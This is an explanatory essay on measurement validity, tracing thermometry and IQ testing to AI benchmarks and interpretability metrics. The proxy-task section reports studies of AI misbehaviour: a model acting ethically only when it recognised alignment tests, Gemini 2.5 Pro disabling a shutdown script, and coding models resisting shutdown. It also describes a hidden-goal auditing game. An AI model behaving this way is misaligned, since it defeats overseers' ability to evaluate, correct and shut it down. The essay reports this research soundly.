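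William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a scale that did not depend on any particular fluid. He based it on the theory of heat engines, in which the best possible efficiency depends only on the two temperatures the engine works between. In the version he reached after James Joule's work on energy, two temperatures have the same ratio as the heat a perfect engine takes in at the hotter one and gives off at the cooler one:

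$$\frac{T_h}{T_c} = \frac{Q_h}{Q_c}$$

If the engine takes in 400 units of heat and gives off 300, the temperatures could be 400 and 300 kelvin. Nobody can build a perfect engine, so Thomson and Joule had to connect the scale to real instruments. They forced gases through a porous plug and measured how much the temperature changed. An ideal gas would stay at the same temperature, so the change helped them work out how far a real gas thermometer departs from the theoretical scale. They had to measure the change with ordinary thermometers, which brought the circularity back, but it now affected only a small correction.

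### Epistemic iteration, step by step

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. It starts from a standard that people accept without proof, which for temperature was the feeling of hot and cold. People then build an instrument that agrees with the standard in clear cases. The fluid in a thermoscope, a tube with no numbers on it, rose near a fire and fell in snow. People can then use the instrument to correct the standard. If you warm one hand, chill the other and put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but the thermoscope gives a single reading. Adding fixed points and numbers turned the thermoscope into a thermometer, and comparing thermometers showed which types were unreliable.

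NYU's notes include a small case that shows why the circle need not be vicious. Daniel Fahrenheit wanted to know the temperature of a mixture of fluids, but the vessel warmed or cooled the mixture unless it was already at the final temperature, which was the unknown. Chang's solution is to guess, measure, set the vessel to the measured temperature and repeat. Suppose that the right answer is 25 degrees, the vessel starts at 50, and the fluid holds ten times as much heat per degree as the vessel. Then

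$$T_{\text{next}} = \frac{10 \times 25 + T_{\text{vessel}}}{11}$$

and the readings are 27.3, 25.2 and 25.0. Only one-eleventh of each error carries over into the next reading, so the experimenter gets close to the answer without knowing it beforehand. The procedure does nothing about faults in the thermometer itself, however. Chang also compares iteration to Newton's method for solving equations, which can fail to settle on any answer if the first guess is bad.

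Chang holds that the result is justified because the instruments and theories support one another. He doubts that scientists can use closeness to the truth as a criterion, because they have no separate access to the truth. *On inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, an essay by a METR staff member, explains the value of agreement differently. When several measures agree, they probably have a common cause, and that cause deserves the name "temperature". A footnote cautions that the measures might be tracking separate properties that happen to go together in the range people have tested. Agreement is stronger evidence of a common cause if the instruments work in different ways.

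For example, in the nineteenth century Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and an electrical device made of two metals, and all of them gave about −40°C. Translation metrics trained on the same human ratings also agree with one another, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are accurate, because they can all inherit the same errors from those ratings.

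### Intelligence tests

Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published their first intelligence scale in 1905 to help French schools identify children who needed special teaching. They started from everyday judgements, much as thermometry started from touch. Their 1908 revision grouped tasks by the age at which most children could do them. Binet warned that the scale did not measure intelligence the way a ruler measures length.

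In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general factor, *g*, was responsible. The pattern has held up, and Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that one component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in people's scores on a set of tests.

But the pattern does not require a general ability. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson suggested that each test draws on many small mental processes and that any two tests share some of them. Suppose there are 100 independent processes, with no general ability behind them, and each test uses a random 50. Two tests will share about 25, so their scores will correlate at 25/50, or 0.5. With ten such tests, the first component accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 55%, of the variance, which is within the range for human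 tests.

In 1923 the American psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. He meant this as a narrow definition to work with until research allowed a broader one. Four years later the physicist Percy Bridgman turned the same idea into a general doctrine, operationalism, which holds that a concept means nothing more than the operations people use to measure it. Strictly applied, this makes length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing a pulse of light two different quantities.

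Operationalism removes the circularity by defining a quantity as whatever its instrument measures, but this means that no measurement can be invalid. In the school district that Koretz and colleagues studied, mathematics scores rose on Test B while pupils did worse than before on Test C. An operationalist would have to say that "achievement-B" had gone up and "achievement-C" had gone down, and could not call either score inflated.

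The same difficulty came up on a much larger scale in the 1980s, when the political scientist James Flynn found that Americans had gained about 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978. He also found that young Dutch men had gained about 20 points in 30 years on a test of abstract patterns. The rise had stayed hidden because test makers reset the average to 100 with each new edition. Flynn doubted that intelligence itself could have grown so much, since the average American of 1932 would have scored about 86 by the standards of 1978.

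Researchers have proposed better nutrition, more schooling, smaller families and familiarity with tests as causes of the rise in IQ scores. Flynn came to favour a change in habits of thought. A modern child asked what dogs and rabbits have in common says that both are mammals, whereas a child in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. If only general intelligence (*g*) had risen, scores on each part of a test should have gone up in proportion to how strongly that part depends on *g*. Instead, gains were large on abstract reasoning and small on vocabulary and arithmetic. In 2004 Wicherts and colleagues compared results from different generations and found that a rise in the underlying abilities could not explain the gains by itself, so an IQ point doesn't mean quite the same thing in different decades.

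### Does the attribute have to exist?

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote the classic account of construct validity in 1955, for cases where psychologists had no accepted criterion to check a test against. They defined a construct by its place in a "nomological network" of expected relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. A theory of reasoning might predict that scores on a reasoning test rise through childhood, correlate strongly with working memory and hardly correlate with eyesight. Each successful prediction supports both the test and the theory. If a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the experiment may be at fault, and the result alone doesn't show which.

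Denny Borsboom and colleagues objected in 2004 that this is the wrong question. They argued that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Among primary-school children, shoe size correlates with reading skill, and with most things that reading skill correlates with, because they all increase with age. By this standard, shoe size is still not a valid test of reading, because differences in reading skill don't cause differences in shoe size. A defender of Cronbach and Meehl can reply that a richer network would rule out shoe size, since its correlation with reading skill should disappear among children of the same age. Borsboom answers that few psychological terms, if any, have a network rich enough to pick out one attribute.

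Freiesleben and Zezulka consider the causal view compatible with a third view, associated with Michael Kane, that validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a score. They read Borsboom as defining valid measurement and Kane as explaining how to argue that a measurement is valid.

Joel Michell argues that psychologists never seriously tested whether attributes such as intelligence are quantities at all. People might differ in intelligence only by rank, as minerals do on the Mohs hardness scale, where the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. This would matter whenever somebody averages scores. If one model scores 4 and 64 on two tests and another scores 25 and 36, the first has the higher average, 34 against 30.5. But if the scores show only rank, their square roots are equally valid because they preserve the order, and those give the second model the higher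 average, 5.5 against 5.

Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied that some statistical models do test this. The simplest is the Rasch model, in which a person with ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability *p*, where

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta - b$$

If Anna's ability is one unit higher than Ben's, her odds of answering a question correctly should be about 2.7 times his, whether the question is easy or hard. Real answers can contradict this prediction, so the assumption that ability is a quantity can be checked, though a good fit is only indirect evidence for it.

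### What separated the two histories

Consistency doesn't separate thermometry from intelligence testing, because intelligence tests do well on something close to Regnault's test. Krakauer cites a study in which independently constructed sets of tests gave general factors that correlated above 0.95. Scores also predict school results and job performance. The difference in subject matter doesn't seem decisive either. Cupples (2018), in *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, finds the same circularity in measures of quality of life. Chang and Barwich (2015), in *Sensory Measurements*, argue that epistemic iteration also works for tests of the sense of smell.

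The larger difference is that physicists could change an object's temperature at will and watch what else changed, whereas psychologists mostly compare people who already differ in many ways. Physicists also had instruments that worked on unrelated principles, while nearly all intelligence tests ask people to solve problems. These advantages helped physicists develop a theory of what temperature is that doesn't refer to any thermometer. Psychologists have no such theory of intelligence, and the correlations fit both Spearman's account and Thomson's.

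Psychologists may just need more time. Regnault's experiments came more than two centuries after the first thermoscopes. Or intelligence, like poverty, may be what some philosophers call a *Ballung* concept, a cluster of loosely related things that no single number can represent without losing part of the meaning. In that case, better tests would lead to several measures instead of one.

### Which history does AI resemble?

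General capability in AI looks much more like intelligence than like temperature. Krakauer treated 39 language models as test-takers and 14 benchmarks as tests. Among the 19 models with scores on all five main benchmarks, one component accounted for 90% of the variance, well above the human figure. But newer models tend to be better at everything, and models are trained on overlapping text, so a large general factor would appear even if the models had no single underlying ability.

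On four of the benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance peaked at 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024. It fell to 64% among models released from September 2024 onward, when models trained for long reasoning appeared. Krakauer suggests that abilities were becoming more specialised. But the 64% figure comes from only four models, and with so few, the first component must account for at least a third of the variance whatever the scores are.

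The METR essay casts doubt on whether capability can be one number in the way temperature is. If one model is better at Python and another at translating Latin, their ranking depends on which tasks the user cares about. It is also unclear whether to measure the network alone or the network with its surrounding software, a choice that greatly affected GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that AI systems have stable hidden attributes, which is the point in dispute. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, propose supplementing benchmark rankings with a profile of separate traits, such as calibration and resistance to suggestion, though each trait would need its own validation.

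In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) recommends Cronbach and Meehl's approach, starting with a network of relations borrowed from human psychology. Researchers can give one model thousands of tests, which no human subject would tolerate, so they could build a far richer network than psychologists have. But the borrowed relations may not hold for a language model, and Freiesleben accepts that the network might have to change.

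Interpretability is closer to thermometry in one important respect, because researchers can switch off part of a network, run it again on the same input and compare the results. Freiesleben considers whether such interventions could meet Borsboom's requirement that a real attribute cause the scores, but finds the evidence fragmentary. Researchers have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks or concepts, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, and nothing comparable for reasoning.

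Interventions can also mislead. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that when researchers disable one component, later ones may partly compensate, so the effect looks smaller than it should. They draw a similar warning from zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing one brain region stops a bird's song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region.

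Interpretability tools also differ from thermometers in what they report. *What makes a good measurement device*, an essay on automating interpretability research, points out that thermometer readings predict which of two objects will cool when they touch: the one with the higher reading. It argues that training a network to imitate people's explanations of neurons is like training one to imitate people's reports of how hot things feel. A commenter replied that human reports may be the most valid measure available if what is being measured exists in people's heads, as perceived warmth does. That defence supports using human reports to score readability, but not to find out what the network computes.

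Researchers have also begun to run versions of Regnault's test. Hu and colleagues cite work showing that SAEs trained separately on the same model can find different individual features, although the broader subspaces those features occupy are reproducible. By Regnault's standard, the subspaces are the better candidates for something real. But neurons and SAE latents are both possible units of description, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists as an open question whether explanations of a network's mechanisms have an objective ground truth. If several kinds of description are each consistent but disagree with one another, researchers won't be able to use Regnault's test to choose between them.

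## What keeps a metric tied to its goal?

Researchers who disagree about what a score measures can still check a particular conclusion drawn from it. For example, a company can test whether its programmers finish sooner with a language model than without one, even if researchers disagree about whether such models have a single underlying ability. The measurement theorist Michael Kane based an approach to validation on checking such conclusions. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) complained that the testing literature explained how to run validation studies but not which ones to run, so people could choose the convenient ones.

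Kane proposes writing out the reasoning that leads from the score to the conclusion, listing its assumptions and testing the most doubtful ones first. In his main example, a college uses an algebra test to decide which students may start calculus and which need a remedial course. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the right algebra and that the pass mark is sensible. It also assumes, usually without saying so, that the remedial course works. If that course teaches nothing, even a perfectly accurate test will not help the students who fail it.

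### From one score to one claim

Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, describe the four steps in Kane's later version: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. Suppose a model solves 80% of SWE-bench Verified, and a manager concludes that the company's programmers will finish their work sooner if they use it. The argument then looks like this:

| Step | What the manager assumes | What the evidence suggests |
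|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A patch that passes the tests has fixed the issue | About 16% of the problems are faulty, and some passing patches don't fix the issue |
| Generalisation | The model would score about the same on other issues from the same 12 projects | The standard error is only 1.8 points, but some of the fixes were in models' training data |
| Extrapolation | The model's patches will be good enough for the company's own code | Maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing patches |
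| **Decision (weakest link)** | Programmers will save more time than they spend checking and repairing patches | The benchmark doesn't record anybody's time, and METR's 2025 trial found that developers were slower with AI |

The last step is the weakest, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to fix an issue by hand and 20 minutes to check a model's patch, and starts again by hand if the patch is bad. If 80% of patches are good, the average time per issue is 20 + 0.2 × 60, or 32 minutes. If only 40% are good, it is 56 minutes. If checking also takes 30 minutes instead of 20, the average is 66 minutes, and the programmer would have been faster without the model. Better tests could correct the 80% figure but wouldn't measure checking time, so the manager would learn more by timing a few programmers than by adding a thousand test items.

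*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) points out that an interpretation of a score can be sound even when a particular use of it isn't. In Cook and Hatala's medical example, the PSA blood test is strongly associated with prostate cancer, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because it leads to unnecessary biopsies and to treatment that often doesn't help. It remains useful for monitoring patients after treatment. Similarly, *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool* (2026), a study of a test for setting up surgical robots, concludes that the scores can guide trainees but can't yet justify accrediting them.

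Decisions with higher stakes need more evidence. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A benchmark good enough for choosing between two research prototypes may not be good enough for that decision.

### Versions for machine learning

Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt Kane's method to benchmarks. They compare the steps of the argument to the spans of a bridge, because one failed step can make the whole argument useless. When the evidence for a step is weak, they narrow the conclusion until the evidence supports it. For ImageNet, they drop the claim that a model's accuracy carries over to image classification in general, but keep the claim that its rank among models mostly does.

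Their other example is a 2017 contest to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds from mostly disadvantaged American families had turned out. Entrants submitted 160 models. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model scored 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. Concluding from these scores that life outcomes are unpredictable requires assuming that the models came close to the best possible one and that the survey had recorded everything relevant. The contest had data on 4,242 families, which is very few for 12,942 variables. Later interviews also revealed causes that the survey had missed, such as one child's strong support from people outside the immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude only that predictions from the data usually available will probably be poor.

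A 2025 position paper by Hanna Wallach and colleagues treats the evaluation of generative AI as a problem of social-science measurement. It separates a broad concept from the explicit definition that researchers adopt, and both of these from the test and its scores. For example, "good code" is a broad concept, "a patch that the maintainers would merge" is a definition, and hidden tests are the measuring instrument. This separation helps people tell whether they disagree about what good code is or about whether the tests detect it. In *Measurement to Meaning*, also from 2025, Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues start from the claim that somebody wants to make and work out what evidence it needs. A score on science questions can directly support a claim about answering such questions, but a claim about reasoning needs much more evidence.

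None of these methods produces evidence by itself. Kane warns that hidden assumptions cause the most trouble, and a developer who writes the argument for their own benchmark is badly placed to find them. Most people who use a benchmark did not build it, so they may find a weak step in the argument but be unable to fix it.

### Checking the metric itself

The most direct check for drift is to repeat the original validation on current methods, as WMT does each year with human judges. This can detect both a validation gap and the effects of optimization. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* explains that one study isn't enough because evidence of a test's validity doesn't carry over to new groups and uses. However, human judgement is expensive, and repeated validation can also mislead, either because of range restriction or because the judges reward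 fluent writing over accurate writing.

Controls that ought to score badly are much easier to run. Researchers can apply the metric to something that lacks the property, as Heap and colleagues did with randomised networks, and see whether the score falls. Sometimes a made-up answer is enough to expose a fault, without anyone training a model. ImageNet's contest counted a model as correct if the right label was among its five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that for a photograph of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" would count as correct. Five sensible guesses that included two other breeds of schnauzer, a mailbox and a street sign would count as wrong if they left out the right label.

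A control can only expose the fault it was designed to detect. A metric that gives random noise a low score may still give a high score to a readable but false explanation. A control can also learn more than it appears to, as with the partly frozen SAEs, whose unfrozen parts could still learn.

Synthetic problems with known answers let researchers test for success as well as failure. Chanin's audit used one to show that some SAE metrics ranked a perfect SAE below flawed ones. Another example is a game in which one team trains a hidden goal into a language model and other teams try to discover it. The organisers know the answer, so they can score the teams without judging how convincing an explanation sounds. But synthetic problems can contain shortcuts that real ones lack. In the hidden-goal game, the teams received a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents, so they could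 find much of the answer with a clever text search.

### The proxy-task proposal

That criticism of the game comes from people who want more tests like it. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers judge interpretability work by "proxy tasks", which have an objective result and stand in for a larger goal, which they call the North Star. To choose a proxy task, they suggest asking whether success at it would really make you believe that you had made progress towards the goal.

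Some researchers use their own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as a warning. They spent much of 2024 on SAEs, but in the first six months after an influential 2023 paper they learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. They could reduce the reconstruction error, but they did not know how small it had to be, or what a given error meant for anyone using the SAE. They learned more by testing whether classifiers built on SAE latents would hold up better on unfamiliar data. This prediction could be proved wrong, and it mostly was.

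Nanda and colleagues' main success story concerns Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in 0% of cases on the company's existing alignment tests. The model had become good at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it did. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations linked to this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. Subtracting the direction might itself have caused some of the misbehaviour if the direction also contained concepts related to misbehaviour. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened but say researchers should check for it.

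Under the proposal, researchers would also try simple methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, Nanda and colleagues began by reading its written reasoning. The model seemed confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. A complicated analysis of its activations might have reached the same answer with far more work, and it would have looked like a success if nobody had tried the simple method for comparison. Simple methods aren't always enough, though. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

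### Do proxy tasks become targets too?

Nanda and colleagues expect metrics to drift from their goals. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but miss every lie from a model careful enough not to write this. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways a task could diverge from the goal, and to change the task when it does. Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, broadly supports the proposal but says its central gap is that it doesn't explain how anyone would notice the divergence, or who should look for it and when.

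One answer is to use the task less often. Jack Lindsey, whose team did the Sonnet 4.5 work, told Nanda and colleagues that he finds objective tasks useful for a final check but not very helpful while his team is following its curiosity. A task that researchers consult every hour will shape their method, much as ROUGE shaped summarisers, and saving it for the end leaves little chance of that.

Other critics worry that proxy tasks will crowd out basic understanding. One commenter on the proposal doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and argued that AI research had already put the study of thinking on hold to pursue more measurable goals. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, compares the field to Venetian glassmaking around 1600. Spectacles were a valuable product, and the Senate doubled Galileo's salary for a telescope that could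 spot distant ships. Galileo had no practical reason to point it at the sky, but when he did, he found the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo was hardly idle, since he had long been working on the great questions of his day. Bau agreed and revised the essay. The revised story supports research guided by a question, which is closer to what Nanda and colleagues recommend than it first appears.

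*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a researcher at OpenAI, makes a more practical case for understanding. People who fix a program by changing settings until it works can't tell when it will break again, and the same is true of people who rely on a safety method without knowing why it works. The essay also argues that ambitious interpretability work does get feedback. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest metrics, so researchers use weaker ones and move to stricter ones as their techniques improve. According to the essay, researchers will find flaws in these metrics and replace them, as in any healthy field.

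Nanda and colleagues concede that their approach might miss some breakthroughs and say that part of the field should pursue basic science. The dispute is mostly about how large that part should be, and neither side has data that could settle it. The group's case against reconstruction error doesn't depend on the answer, because even a researcher who only wants to understand a network needs predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

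### Several metrics at once

Researchers often report several metrics in the hope that no method can exploit them all. How much this helps depends on whether the metrics make the same mistakes. If *k* metrics each have error variance *σ*² and every pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, the error variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Averaging five metrics removes 80% of the error variance if their errors are unrelated, but only 16% if the errors correlate at 0.8. At that correlation, adding more metrics of the same kind could never remove more than 20%. This is why AutoRank still overrated translation systems tuned to learned metrics. A few metrics that work on different principles are more useful than many similar ones.

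Publishing the separate scores, as SPEC required, also helps. But a long list of results gives researchers more chances to emphasise the ones that favour their method. They can reduce this risk by naming the main metric before they see any scores.

### Dynabench and renewed tests

Hidden or newly written test items can reveal leaked answers and overfitting, but not a faulty scoring rule. They cost money to write, and someone trustworthy has to keep them secret. The most ambitious attempt to renew tests continuously was Dynabench, a web platform that Facebook's AI researchers launched in 2020. Douwe Kiela and colleagues described it the following year in *Dynabench*. People tried to write items that a current model would get wrong but other people would get right, and the model answered each one live. Developers could train a better model on the collected items, and people would then try to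 fool that one. The first four tasks were question answering, sentiment analysis, hate speech detection and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

The platform made saturation less likely, because the test became harder as models improved. But its items over-represented the weaknesses of whichever model people had been trying to fool. Suppose models A and B each fail on 10% of ordinary questions, but on different ones. A test made only of questions that fooled A would give A zero and B a high score, although the two are equally good. Similarly, Samuel Bowman and George Dahl argued in 2021 that collecting questions this way can leave out what models already do well, so that the test no longer represents the task. In 2023, Ali Shirali, Rediet Abebe and Moritz Hardt proved that in a simple mathematical model of the process, improvement can stall after only three rounds.

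Facebook later handed Dynabench to MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs shared benchmarks. Dynabench continued to host datasets and contests but never replaced fixed benchmarks, which developers still use when they announce new models. When a test changes every year, it is hard to compare this year's score with last year's. WMT chooses new texts without first checking which systems fail on them, so its tests avoid the bias towards one model's weaknesses, and it runs all the systems on the same texts.

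### Trials with people

A trial that measures whether people do better with a tool tests the decision step directly. METR's 2025 trial randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster, so a survey of their opinions would have given the wrong answer.

Such trials are slow and expensive, and they measure one tool used by one group of people. In AI they also go out of date quickly, since developers may have released several better models by the time the results appear. They are a poor way to choose among fifty variants of a method. They are best used to check occasionally whether the quick, inexpensive metric researchers use for that choice still predicts what happens to users. An interpretability researcher could run a similar trial by giving some auditors SAE latents and others only a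 simple baseline, and comparing how many planted faults each group finds.

### When should a field retire a metric?

A saturated or leaked test only needs new items, but the scoring rule must be dropped when its ranking of current methods differs from that of a trustworthy check by more than noise could explain. Amer's question about who should check a metric, and when, suggests that a field should set a date for the next validation when it adopts the metric, and give the job to people whose own methods are not being ranked. Those people should also decide in advance how much disagreement is too much, because researchers who have used a metric for ten years will find reasons to keep it.

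A metric can be retired from one use and kept for another. FID is still useful for tracking a single training run, much as the PSA test remained in use after routine screening ended. A replacement must also be validated separately before anyone relies on it, as OpenAI's short-lived recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro showed.

The main drawback of replacing a metric is that new results can't be compared directly with old ones. Researchers can reduce this problem by scoring the same systems on both metrics for a while. If the two sets of scores follow a line, as they did for the old and new ImageNet images, researchers can convert old results approximately. Conversion fails when the two metrics rank systems differently, which is also when a replacement is most needed. For example, if system A scores 40 on the old metric and 70 on the new one, while system B scores 42 and 60, no formula that turns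 higher old scores into higher new scores can fit both systems.

Researchers can still rescore both systems if somebody kept their outputs. *SummEval* collected summaries from earlier systems, so it could test many metrics on the same set. Saved outputs don't help when the test items change, because someone then has to run the old systems again, and companies often withdraw old models. But when only the scoring rule changes, a public archive of outputs removes most of the work of switching.
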